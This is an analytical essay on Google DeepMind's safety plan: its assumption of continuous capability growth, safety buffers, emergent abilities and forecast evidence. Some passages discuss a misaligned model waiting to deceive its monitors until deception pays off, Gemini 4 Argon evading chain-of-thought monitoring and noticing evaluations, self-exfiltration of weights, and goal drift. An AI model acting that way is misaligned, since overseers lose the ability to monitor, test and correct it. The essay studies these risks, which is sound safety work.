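Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capability will grow "fairly smoothly and predictably" with computation, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to these inputs. They call this approximate continuity. The plan can cope with a surge in AI research only if this assumption holds.

The definition allows two kinds of sudden progress. A model can suddenly get much better at one narrow task, because the definition covers only general capability. General capability can also rise sharply in a short time, as long as the inputs do too.

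Shah and colleagues say the assumption rules out, for example, a single step from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. They think such a step would very likely bring a major problem they had not foreseen.

The plan's extended abstract adds that inputs should grow relatively gradually, which is partly under the developer's control. A hundredfold increase in computation, like those between the early GPT generations, can produce a large jump in capability that the added computation fully explains. The assumption of continuity is therefore most useful to a developer who increases inputs in small steps, or who tests a model repeatedly during a large step.

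### What rests on continuity

If capability grows without large jumps, a company can test its safety measures as its models improve and discover its mistakes while the consequences are still small. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions in a test, then 85% with the next, slightly more capable model. The company can find out why and fix the monitor before it trains another model. After a large jump, the monitor might catch only 10% of the harmful actions of a model that could already do serious damage.

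Continuity also limits how far ahead the company has to prepare. Shah and colleagues design their measures for capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several scales of training and leave more powerful ones for later.

Within that range, Shah and colleagues extrapolate trends and build defenses in advance. If models are getting better at offensive hacking, the company can improve its detection of misuse before the models become dangerous. If models are getting closer to being able to copy their own weights out of the company, it can harden their sandboxes first. Shah and colleagues stress that they still need foresight, and the assumption only justifies using trends to get it.

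Extrapolation requires knowing what current models can do. Shah and colleagues expect the users of released models to help, since together they are likely to discover abilities that the developer missed. A model used only inside the company, for example for AI research, has fewer users, and they give it a narrower range of tasks. Their use therefore reveals less about the model's abilities, even though acceleration makes this information most necessary in such cases.

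### Which surprises are tolerable

The less predictable progress is, the wider a developer's safety margins have to be, and in the extreme case adequate protection would be impractical. Shah and colleagues still accept sudden improvements that meet three conditions, so their plan doesn't need perfect predictability.

- Not too large: a model must not go from completely incapable of a task to reliably capable in a single jump. A moderately large jump carries some risk, but the severe harms in the plan mostly require complex plans, which an unreliable model would fail to carry out.
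- Not too frequent: surprises must be rare enough that the company can deal with them at reasonable expense. It can respond to some of them with an emergency effort, but it can't run on emergency efforts all the time.
- Not too general: the improvement must be confined to a narrow capability. Real tasks need several abilities, so the ones that have not improved will probably hold the model back.

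The argument about complex plans is reassuring only up to a point, because a smooth improvement in per-step reliability can turn a model that almost never succeeds into one that usually does. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, and a single failure ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 0.5% of its attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 8%, and at 99% in 61%. Real attackers can often retry a failed step, so these numbers are only an illustration.

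If a jump in capability is confined to a narrow area, that limits the risk from misalignment more than the risk from misuse. A model that suddenly becomes excellent at writing exploits but still plans badly probably can't run a long attack alone, but a skilled criminal using it can supply the planning.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, raises a related problem in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* (2025). He accepts that developers should mostly plan for continuous progress, but he doesn't consider the assumption safe. He argues that even if capability grows smoothly, behavior can change abruptly once a new strategy starts to work. For example, a misaligned model might have no reason to deceive its monitors while it would probably get caught. As its chance of success rose from 20% to 40% to 60%, its behavior might stay the same until deception became worth the risk. Until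 then, its developers would see its ability improve steadily without any increase in deception. They therefore need to test whether a model could deceive them, even if it has never tried.

### How long a safety buffer lasts

Developers apply the assumption through safety buffers, the margins between the warning level and the dangerous level of capability. According to Shah and colleagues, developers currently set these buffers in either effective compute or months.

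A buffer measured in effective compute is useful only if capability rises smoothly and predictably as effective compute grows. If a model could go from harmless to dangerous within one doubling, a buffer of two doublings might give no warning.

The growth rates in the plan show how much time a buffer provides. The computation for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, which is two doublings. Algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, or 1.5 times a year. Effective compute therefore doubles 3.5 times a year. A fourfold buffer is two doublings wide, so it lasts

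2 / 3.5 = 0.57 years

or about seven months. Now suppose that AI takes over much of the research and algorithmic progress becomes ten times as fast, while computation grows as before. Efficiency then doubles 15 times a year and effective compute 17 times. The same buffer lasts 2/17 of a year, or about six weeks.

The company will usually get less notice than that, because it tests only at intervals. Suppose it tests each time effective compute doubles. A model can fall just short of the warning level in one test and be almost a full doubling above it by the next, which leaves only about one doubling before the danger level. The table shows how this worst case changes with the pace of algorithmic progress. Its last column gives the buffer the company would need to have at least three months to prepare.

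| Algorithmic progress | Doublings of effective compute per year | A fourfold buffer lasts | Shortest notice | Buffer needed for three months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical pace | 3.5 | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 3.7-fold |
| Three times as fast | 6.5 | 3.7 months | 1.8 months | 6.2-fold |
| Ten times as fast | 17 | 6 weeks | 3 weeks | 38-fold |

A wider buffer also has drawbacks. With a 38-fold margin, the warning would go off for models far less capable than the dangerous ones, so the company would have to prepare for many dangers that were still distant. The company would also have to extrapolate over five doublings instead of two, which requires more confidence in the trend.

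Setting the buffer in months doesn't avoid the problem. At the faster pace, effective compute would grow about 970-fold in seven months. To get seven months' warning, the company would have to recognize the danger in a model with about 1/970 of the dangerous model's effective compute.

A single discovery can also use up a buffer. If researchers find a way to train models with a quarter of the computation, effective compute quadruples at once, without any new chips. A developer that tracks only its spending on computation would miss this. Developers have to re-estimate how close their next model will be to the danger level after every major improvement in their algorithms.

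Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the company's policy, puts the idea into practice through "alert thresholds". These are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. At that level, the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. If progress becomes too fast for the buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level, the company may test more often or change the threshold. It can also reset a threshold after an alert if it decides that the model is still far from the critical level. Being able to adjust the buffer in both directions is sensible when progress is uneven, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of the people who adjust it.

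### Whether people can react in time

Filan's objection to the plan is that the people who have to use those six weeks need roughly the same number of days to run an experiment, think about the result and change a safety measure, however fast AI research is going. Smooth progress relative to research effort doesn't give them more time to do this.

Some of the plan's own tests may be too slow to finish in time. If a trial of how much a model helps human participants takes eight weeks, it can't finish within a six-week buffer, and adding more AI researchers won't make the participants learn faster.

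The company's rules also change slowly. Google DeepMind has published four versions of the Framework since May 2024, seven to nine months apart, according to its *Frontier safety* page. At the faster pace, a fourfold buffer would run out five or six times between versions. The company can change its tests without publishing a new version, but its list of critical capabilities might fall far behind.

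Albanie answered that the company would measure progress by the research ability of its models instead of by the calendar, and would continually project its safety buffers forward. Filan restated this as a rolling schedule in which the company always has measures that it expects to work through the next doubling of research input. When the input has grown by a factor of 1.3, the company works out measures for the period after that. Albanie agreed with this description.

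When research input has grown by a factor of 1.3, about 62% of the doubling time remains. The company then has seven and a half months to prepare the next measures if research input doubles once a year, or a little over four days if it doubles every week. At the weekly pace, the company would depend on AI labor, which Albanie called "a fairly foundational component" of the approach.

Albanie added that halting development was not an axiom of the plan. Only a lack of safeguards that worked within short intervals would trigger a halt, not the short intervals themselves. He acknowledged that the two could easily coincide in practice.

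This reply is coherent, but it makes the plan depend mostly on the company's measurements, its AI labor and its willingness to stop, rather than on continuity.

### Measuring research ability

Google DeepMind has started to measure what Albanie's reply requires. The Framework includes two critical levels for research ability. A model reaches the lower level when people have used it to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates, and the higher level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. The company may use data on its own progress, as well as tests, to judge how close a model is. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does, so its own experience should show roughly what a model can do.

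Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies this approach to the company's newest leading model. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. If that is right, the six-week buffer is still hypothetical.

Data on a company's own progress can lag, though. The lower level describes an acceleration that has already happened, so the alert threshold has to trigger earlier, when only parts of the process have sped up. As long as people are the bottleneck, automating one more component may barely change the pace, but automating the last one could change it a great deal, and earlier data would not show by how much.

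Tests can also give wrong results if a model recognizes them. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), his review of the report, Mowshowitz writes that the new model is much more aware of when it is being evaluated. He finds the effect on the results unclear, with evidence in both directions. A buffer can absorb some error, but if a test understates a model's ability by one doubling of effective compute, a fourfold buffer shrinks to twofold. With tests at every doubling, the shortest notice at the faster pace then falls from three weeks to nothing.

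### Trusting the work and being willing to stop

A company can use AI labor to meet a shorter deadline only if it can trust the results without months of checking. The plan relies on bootstrapping to establish that trust. A more immediate safeguard is to monitor the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often evade this monitoring when it has an incentive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. That drop in performance provides some protection for now, because difficult safety research is the work the company would most want to hand over to AI.

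The Framework requires less than the halt Albanie describes. When a model reaches one of the critical levels for AI research, Google DeepMind must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model or uses it internally in high-risk ways. For "further development", it needs only to have secured the weights to the recommended level, or to judge that other security is adequate or that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

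The company could therefore lack a convincing safety case for using a model and still train the next one. The rule would slow the feedback loop if the company treated automated AI research as a high-risk internal use and stopped it. But staff could continue the research without the model, and managers would decide which uses counted as high-risk. Google DeepMind could still halt development, as Albanie said it would have to, but the policy it uses to make these decisions doesn't require it to.

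*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, describes the latest version of the framework as an improvement but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Mowshowitz thinks the main AI companies have made reasonable decisions so far, though none is willing to commit to anything. Companies would have the most to lose from halting during rapid acceleration, when a few weeks could decide which of them had the most capable AI, so that is a poor time to leave the decision to them.

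### What would refute the assumption

It is hard to say what would disprove continuity, because AI labor counts as an input. Suppose the amount of AI research doubles every week for ten weeks, and capability rises as much as the 1,024-fold increase would suggest. Capability would shoot up when plotted against time but follow a smooth curve when plotted against research effort. The assumption would still hold, even though the company may have had no chance to react.

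Shah and colleagues say in a footnote that they count sufficiently drastic acceleration as a jump, because it would have much the same consequences. Capability must accelerate relative to computation, research effort and data, however, and acceleration relative to time doesn't qualify. The footnote therefore covers a case in which each doubling of inputs brings much more progress than the last. It doesn't cover the ten-week explosion, so the assumption can be true while the plan fails.

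A new model would clearly count against this assumption if it used about the same inputs as its predecessor but reliably did a broad range of tasks that the older model could not do at all. The drastic acceleration described in the footnote would also clearly count against it. If several doublings of inputs had each added about five points to a broad measure of ability and the next doubling added thirty, the old trend would have been useless for planning.

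Both tests require measuring research effort, and there is no obvious way to count research done by AI systems. Suppose a company replaces 10,000 copies of a model with 10,000 copies of a successor that is five times as productive. If the company counts copies, its research effort has not changed, and faster progress looks like a jump. If it adjusts for productivity, its research effort has risen fivefold, and the same progress is on trend.

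The adjustment is reasonable, since a better researcher does contribute more. But it becomes circular if the company infers productivity from how fast AI is improving. The company would then treat any jump in capability as proof of a jump in research effort, so no observation could refute the assumption. To avoid this, the company has to measure productivity separately, for instance on a fixed set of research tasks, before it sees how much the next model has improved.

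The word "large" is also vague. Mowshowitz says it is "not clear" how large, frequent or general an advance would have to be to break the assumption. His criticism is fair. Shah and colleagues come closest to giving a number for size when they discuss leaps from chance accuracy to above 90% in one round of scaling, but they don't say how frequent surprises would have to be, or how many tasks an improvement would have to affect, to break the assumption.

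The history of AI doesn't settle whether capability grows without large jumps. Mowshowitz describes GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as relatively discontinuous jumps, at least from the outside. But outsiders didn't see the intermediate versions, and as Shah and colleagues note, the total computation behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is unknown. Without knowing the inputs, outsiders can't tell whether these models broke a trend or followed it in large steps. Google describes Gemini 4 Argon as a significant step up from its earlier models, which leaves the same question open.

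A company could make the assumption testable by writing down its expectations before each training run. It would record the inputs, how it counts AI labor, the range of scores it predicts on a broad set of tasks, and how large an error would count as a jump. If it predicted 40% to 50% and the model scored 52%, it could improve the forecast, but a score of 85% would mean the assumption had failed by the company's own standard.

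Such a record would also help when the cause of a surprise is unclear. Someone may later find an input that explains the result, perhaps that AI researchers had contributed more than anyone realized. AI progress might then still count as continuous, but the explanation would come too late for people who relied on the forecast. For safety planning, a company should treat any forecast error larger than its buffer as a jump, even if it later finds the cause.

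## The evidence for and against sudden jumps

Shah and colleagues support the assumption of approximate continuity with four claims:

1. Large jumps are rare in technologies that people work hard to improve.
2. Broad measures of AI capability have not shown large, sudden jumps.
3. Dramatic jumps on single tasks are rare, and the way researchers score those tasks may explain them.
4. The specific reasons people have given to expect a future jump are unconvincing.

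They consider this evidence "relatively robust". Whether it is robust enough depends on how large a jump the plan can withstand. At the historical pace, a fourfold safety buffer lasts about seven months, so a jump equal to a year of ordinary progress would use up all of it at once.

### Jumps in other technologies

Shah and colleagues expect fairly smooth progress wherever many people try to improve the same thing, because the work splits into many smaller problems. If progress is the sum of 20 equal contributions and one suddenly doubles, the total rises by only 5%. If the contributions depend on each other, a breakthrough in one has little effect until the others improve too. Researchers also tend to make the easiest improvements first, so a single huge improvement gets harder to find.

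AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) provides a historical check on this reasoning. Its researchers collected inventions that might have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each they found a measure, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day, and worked out how fast it had been improving. They then calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each invention had skipped. For example, if a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, and five years later an invention raised it to 800, that would be 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

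They recorded jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new value plainly broke it. Of 38 trends, 20 contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 contained one that was both large and robust.

Grace (2020) describes the ten events behind the large, robust jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first intercontinental missile. The most famous is the development of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as strong as TNT to twice as strong, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

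The figure of 12 trends out of 38 probably overstates how common jumps are, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain them. It treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The trends also cover long periods. On average, each had one large, robust jump per thousand years, which implies a chance of about 0.5% over five years. Counting data points instead of years gives a higher estimate. About 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps, and AI produces new data points much faster than bridge-building does. If a broad AI benchmark sees four new records a year, the chance of at least one such jump in five years is 1 − 0.986²⁰, or about 25%. It isn't obvious which method is better.

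A bigger problem is that the historical count leaves out smaller jumps. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the two AI trends it looked at, chess and image recognition. But AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the deep learning boom, was a few years ahead of the previous trend, according to Grace. That trend covered only two years, so the figure is rough. Chess programs made a jump of just over five years in 2007, according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. Both jumps were too small for the historical count but several times longer than a seven-month buffer. The base rates are a good reason not to expect a sudden jump of a century's progress, but they provide little evidence about jumps of a year or two.

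AI Impacts also measured progress against time, while the plan's assumption is about progress relative to inputs. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had previously spent on explosives research. Some of the jump in explosive power therefore came from a jump in inputs, which the assumption allows.

The size of a jump can also depend on which trend one fits to the earlier data. The SS Great Eastern, a steamship from 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth rate had already been rising. If AI research accelerates, forecasters will face the same ambiguity.

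### Averages over many tasks

Evidence from AI itself is more relevant. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which David Owen predicted scores on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects from mathematics to law. When he extrapolated to models with ten times the training computation, his predictions were off by up to 20 percentage points. At the historical rate, the computation used in the largest training runs grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a forecast of 50% made that far ahead would be compatible with any score from 30% to 70%. Forecasts this precise can rule out a jump from random guessing to near-perfect scores, but a developer could not use them to predict which model will cross a warning level.

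Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, made much closer predictions. They trained 104 language models of different sizes and predicted results in two stages. A power law first gives a model's prediction error, or loss L, from its training computation. A second formula turns the loss into an average error rate over many tasks:

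error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ are estimated from smaller models. Gadre and colleagues used this method to predict a larger model's average error rate on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, with a twentieth of the computation that the larger model needed.

The method was far less accurate for single tasks. On HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, its predictions of the error rate were off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training data. Even the average was hard to predict without a fairly large model to extrapolate from. When the team left the largest model out of the fit, the relative error for the average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

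Gadre and colleagues also picked the 17 tasks from a set of 46 because at least one small model scored ten points above chance on them. This excluded tasks that every small model fails, where a later jump would be most surprising. They report that adding tasks near chance level, such as MMLU, does not invalidate their results. But their target model used only about 1/3,500 as much training computation as GPT-4, so their results come from a far smaller scale than that of the systems the plan is about.

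Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used existing models instead of training new ones. They compared 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Scores on eight standard benchmarks rose and fell together so closely that one number per model, roughly a weighted average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Within a family, this number S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the training computation C:

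S = θ log C + ν

Shah and colleagues infer that something like general competence grows smoothly across five orders of magnitude of computation, a 100,000-fold range.

But the constants θ and ν differ between families. One developer may have better data or training methods than another and get a much higher S from the same computation. Ruan and colleagues found that computation alone predicted performance poorly across families. If a developer changes its methods, it moves to a new line, and the old line doesn't show where the new one starts. Shah and colleagues accept that a radically different training technique could bring a sudden improvement within the current paradigm, though they think this is unlikely.

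An average over many subjects does not guarantee early warning either. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists MMLU, one of the benchmarks that Owen found fairly predictable, as an example of a sudden rise. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing on average over its 57 subjects, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did substantially better. These findings are compatible because the larger models used 30 to 50 times as much computation, and a smooth curve can rise a long way over that range. But a developer with only the smaller models would have seen no sign of the rise in their average scores.

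### Single tasks

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it can't be predicted just by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For example, versions of GPT-3 trained with less than about 2 × 10²² FLOP had almost no success at simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, but performance improved sharply above that level.

When scores on a task stay flat as models grow, people can easily mistake this for a permanent limit. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design but used about eight times as much training computation, later did better than chance.

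Shah and colleagues searched the literature for abilities that went from chance to above 90% and found only a few. These included GPT-3's performance on MAWPS, a set of math word problems, and GPT-4's on Hindsight Neglect, in which the model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Most other reported jumps were no larger than 50 points. The GPT-3 and GPT-4 jumps both involved roughly a tenfold increase in training computation or more, which is rare from one model to the next. A developer that tested intermediate versions might have anticipated the rise.

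Ruan and colleagues tested whether better data would make such jumps predictable. With only five models across many orders of magnitude, a steep but smooth curve can look like a sudden jump. They took four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including two-digit multiplication and unscrambling words, and fitted S-shaped curves to the results of weaker models. The curves predicted the stronger models' results well. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions also held up when they checked them against 20 newer models about four months later.

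These forecasts are some of the best evidence for the assumption because they came before the results. But the formulas predict a model's score on a hard task from its scores on easier benchmarks, so a developer needs either the finished model or a forecast of the easier scores. Developers can use the formulas to predict which other abilities a model with a given general ability will have, but not how much general ability a new training method will produce.

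### How the score creates a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the choice of measure explains most reported cases of emergence. Most of the cases they found in BIG-Bench came from measures that give credit only for an exact answer or the correct option.

Like the 50-step attack, a ten-step plan may fail if any single step fails. If the plan needs every step, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the plan succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

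| Reliability per step | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

From the first row to the last, the same models improve by 19 points when a researcher scores each step, but by about 80 points when only completed plans count. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to measures that give partial credit, such as how many characters separate an answer from the correct one, the curves became smoother and more predictable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which accuracy jumps while the probability of the correct next word changes smoothly.

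Shah and colleagues don't think this settles the matter in their favour. Attackers and ordinary users both care whether the whole task succeeds, so the abrupt measure is often the one that matters. To predict it from the smooth one, a developer has to know how many steps the task has, whether one failure makes others more likely, and how often the model can repair its own mistakes. Shah and colleagues also worry that researchers may find the right smooth measure only after a jump has happened. Some tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests, have no obvious smooth measure.

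Running more attempts can reveal an ability that a small test misses. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the ten-step plan about once in 1,024 attempts. In a test with 100 attempts, it has a 91% chance of scoring zero. In 10,000 attempts, it would succeed about ten times, and the developer could track that rate from one model to the next. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend larger tests and many more samples, although this gets expensive for tasks that take a model hours.

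Some jumps remain even when scoring gives partial credit. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, scored partly trained models on multiple-choice exams using accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in all its probabilities. On all three measures, performance began to improve quickly only after the loss had fallen below a certain level.

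*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a more abstract counterexample: a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. Changing the scoring cannot make a network with too few layers succeed.

Developers know their models' loss and number of layers, so neither result means that abilities appear at random. But developers don't know the threshold for an ability that no model has yet. Wei and colleagues had the same difficulty with six BIG-Bench tasks, on which small models assigned gradually higher probability to the correct answer while their accuracy stayed near chance. The researchers could see this improvement but could not use it to predict when accuracy would rise.

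Part of the remaining dispute is over how to define emergence. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that the argument that emergence is a mirage is based on defining it as unpredictability, so an ability that becomes predictable under another measure doesn't count as emergent. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it grows smoothly on a finer measure. Developers can leave that question open and ask whether they would have forecast the ability in time to prepare.

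### When progress builds up behind a threshold

Shah and colleagues find the most compelling argument for future jumps to be that AI might cross a threshold, such as a certain level of coherence in reasoning, that unlocks many new abilities at once. A small precedent is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues report that it did no better than ordinary prompting until models were trained with about 10²³ FLOP of computation.

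Shah and colleagues reply that performance with chain-of-thought prompting improves smoothly, and that this threshold is only the point where one rising curve overtakes another. They expect the effect to be minimal because other technologies have thresholds too, yet jumps are still rare.

The historical cases are weaker evidence for sudden jumps in AI progress than they seem, because Grace links several of the ten large jumps to thresholds. For years, planes got faster without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed without stopping. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner, and years of gains in aircraft speed showed up in the record all at once.

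Something similar could happen if a model kept learning more about biology and programming but was too unreliable to use that knowledge in a long project. Once it became reliable enough, much of the knowledge would become useful at once. Such jumps can be foreseeable, though. Grace thinks someone watching trends in rocket speed could plausibly have predicted the jump that came with intercontinental missiles. To predict a jump in AI, a developer would likewise have to track each ability separately, including the one that currently holds the others back.

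### Theories of a future jump

In 2008, Yudkowsky named five factors that could make AI progress very fast:

- Cascades: one advance makes another possible, which makes a third possible.
- Cycles: a process feeds its output back into itself, like a nuclear chain reaction.
- Insight: one idea makes a whole range of problems much easier.
- Recursion: an AI improves the methods by which it thinks, including those it uses to improve itself.
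- Unknown unknowns: something happens that nobody thought of.

Shah and colleagues expect all five to matter. They agree that cycles and recursion could cause drastic acceleration in calendar time, but they don't expect any of the five to cause a jump relative to inputs. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* similarly argues that many of Yudkowsky's arguments also support fast but continuous progress. This is fair for the feedback loops. Insight is a harder case because a single idea can greatly improve results without much more research effort. The reply to the insight argument depends on the claim that very large insights are rare in a crowded field.

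Another argument for sudden jumps comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently in evolutionary terms, yet only humans built cities and rockets, so a small improvement in a brain may have enormous effects. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build rockets. AI developers do try to improve useful abilities directly, so they would probably first build systems somewhat worse than people. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence.

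Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued more generally in 2018 that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly less capable one, which will already have changed the world a good deal. AI Impacts similarly argues that although a developer can copy a new system onto many machines at once, the system usually replaces one that was only slightly worse.

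Progress might also jump if people discovered a single, simple algorithm behind intelligence. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things before, and large jumps have still been rare. This is a weak reply to anyone with a specific reason to think intelligence is unusual, such as Byrnes, who expects a more powerful method based on how the brain learns.

Even if AI improves steadily, its value could change suddenly, for example when it becomes slightly better than the people it competes with. AI Impacts replies that people who expect a large reward for reaching some level will spend more to get there. In the plan's terms, the inputs then rise along with the reward. But this happens only if people foresee the reward. According to Grace, scientists seem not to have understood that nuclear weapons were possible until it was already well worth trying to build them on a huge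 scale.

AI Impacts finds the arguments for a jump "uncompelling, but not decisively so". That seems about right, since most of the replies to them show that general features of AI don't naturally lead to a jump, but none shows that a jump can't happen.

A different worry is the "sharp left turn", which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described in 2022. He expects that at some point an AI's capabilities will generalize to many new areas but its alignment will not. For example, a model trained to behave well on everyday questions might become good at science, business and hacking without its good behavior carrying over to those areas.

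Later that year, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided this scenario into separate claims: capabilities generalize widely, alignment methods that used to work then fail, and people can't intervene in time. They treated a sudden transition as optional. Their analysis shows that the danger does not depend on a jump, because capability could grow smoothly and still move past the situations in which a developer had tested its alignment methods. Smooth growth would give the developer a chance to notice the failures, provided they were visible in weaker models. Krakovna and one of her co-authors, Vikrant Varma, later worked on the 2025 plan.

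### Faster growth since 2024

The studies of predictability that the plan cites are from 2024 or earlier. Since then, AI has improved faster than the older trends suggested. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A September 2026 update puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so progress sped up and then stayed fairly steady. A forecast based on the old rate of about 8 points a year would have been 7 points too low after one year and 14 after two. A developer that regularly updates its forecast can cope with an error that grows this gradually.

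METR's results are harder to interpret. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time by other groups are closer to four months.

Small improvements in per-step reliability could produce such growth, as the arithmetic of the ten-step plan suggests. A model that succeeds at 95% of steps has an even chance of completing a task with 13 or 14 steps, while one that succeeds at 99% has an even chance of completing a task with 69.

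In May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. A much more capable model might now get nearly the same result as a slightly more capable one, so this test could fail to detect a sudden jump.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported that progress on its cyberattack tasks was faster than the earlier trend. Cyber skill is a narrow capability, so even a jump in it would not refute the assumption, but it is one of the capabilities most likely to help someone cause severe harm.

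All three trends are measured in calendar time, so they are consistent with the assumption if inputs accelerated too. Inputs probably did accelerate, since developers began to scale up post-training around September 2024. But the change in methods also looks a little like a jump. If the tenfold saving in pretraining that Epoch AI estimated counts as a gain in effective compute, it is far larger than a fourfold buffer. OpenAI may have made this gain in many small steps, but a competitor that learned of the method from a released model could have made much of it at once.

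The studies of predictability don't help much with this case. Gadre and colleagues left out post-training, and Ruan and colleagues tested emergence on models without it. The best evidence for smooth scaling therefore concerns pretraining, while much of the recent progress came from post-training.

### What outsiders cannot check

Gadre and colleagues knew their models' inputs because they trained the models themselves. Ruan and colleagues could calculate training computation for models whose developers had published the network's size and the amount of data, but not for closed models such as GPT-4. Shah and colleagues therefore had to rely on Epoch AI's estimates to judge GPT-4's jump on Hindsight Neglect.

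Such estimates are good enough for broad comparisons, like the one Epoch AI made between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, but they have wide margins of error. If an outsider knows a model's effective compute only to within a factor of three in either direction, the highest plausible value is nine times the lowest. Effective compute has grown about 11-fold a year, so a factor of nine corresponds to about 11 months of progress. A jump of that size could go unnoticed, although it would exceed the seven-month buffer.

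Training computation is also the easiest input to estimate. Outsiders know even less about algorithmic improvements and about research done by AI, which will matter more as AI takes over more of the work.

Google DeepMind has these figures for its own models. If it recorded a forecast before each training run, it could publish the forecast's error in doublings of effective compute without revealing how much computation it used. An outside auditor with access to the records could check that each forecast was made before the run.

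## The risks the plan postpones and the signs it said to watch

Shah and colleagues also rely on smooth progress when they decide which risks to work on. In Section 2 of their paper, they write that a developer can either address a risk now, by choosing research areas and building safeguards, or defer it until there is more evidence about the capability that would cause it. They defer risks that no currently foreseeable improvement in AI would create. Later evidence may show that a worry was unfounded. If it was justified, the evidence should show how the capability works, which makes a safeguard much easier to design.

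Waiting is safe only if the capability doesn't arrive in one jump and safety research speeds up along with the rest of AI research. Shah and colleagues state both conditions. Someone also has to look for warning signs and act on them early enough. If a safeguard takes a year to develop, a sign that appears six months before the danger is too late, even if capability grows smoothly.

### Goal drift

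Goal drift is a change in a model's goals as it reasons and learns in use. Models learn mostly in training, but they also learn from the text they are working on, which is called in-context learning. If in-context learning became powerful enough, a model might develop new concepts after its release. The goals it learned in training might then refer to things that are no longer part of how it understands the world, a problem known as an ontological crisis.

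Suppose a developer trains a hospital records agent never to share a patient's data without consent. After months of work, the agent has developed its own way of describing the records, which includes predictions about patients' relatives. The rule doesn't settle whether a prediction about a relative counts as that person's data. The agent has to reinterpret the rule, and nobody has trained or tested it on how to do that.

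The plan does cover a similar problem called goal misgeneralization, in which a model pursues the wrong goal in a situation that its training didn't include. Robust training can uncover such cases by exposing the model to more situations in advance. But it is much harder to test every belief an agent might form after months of learning.

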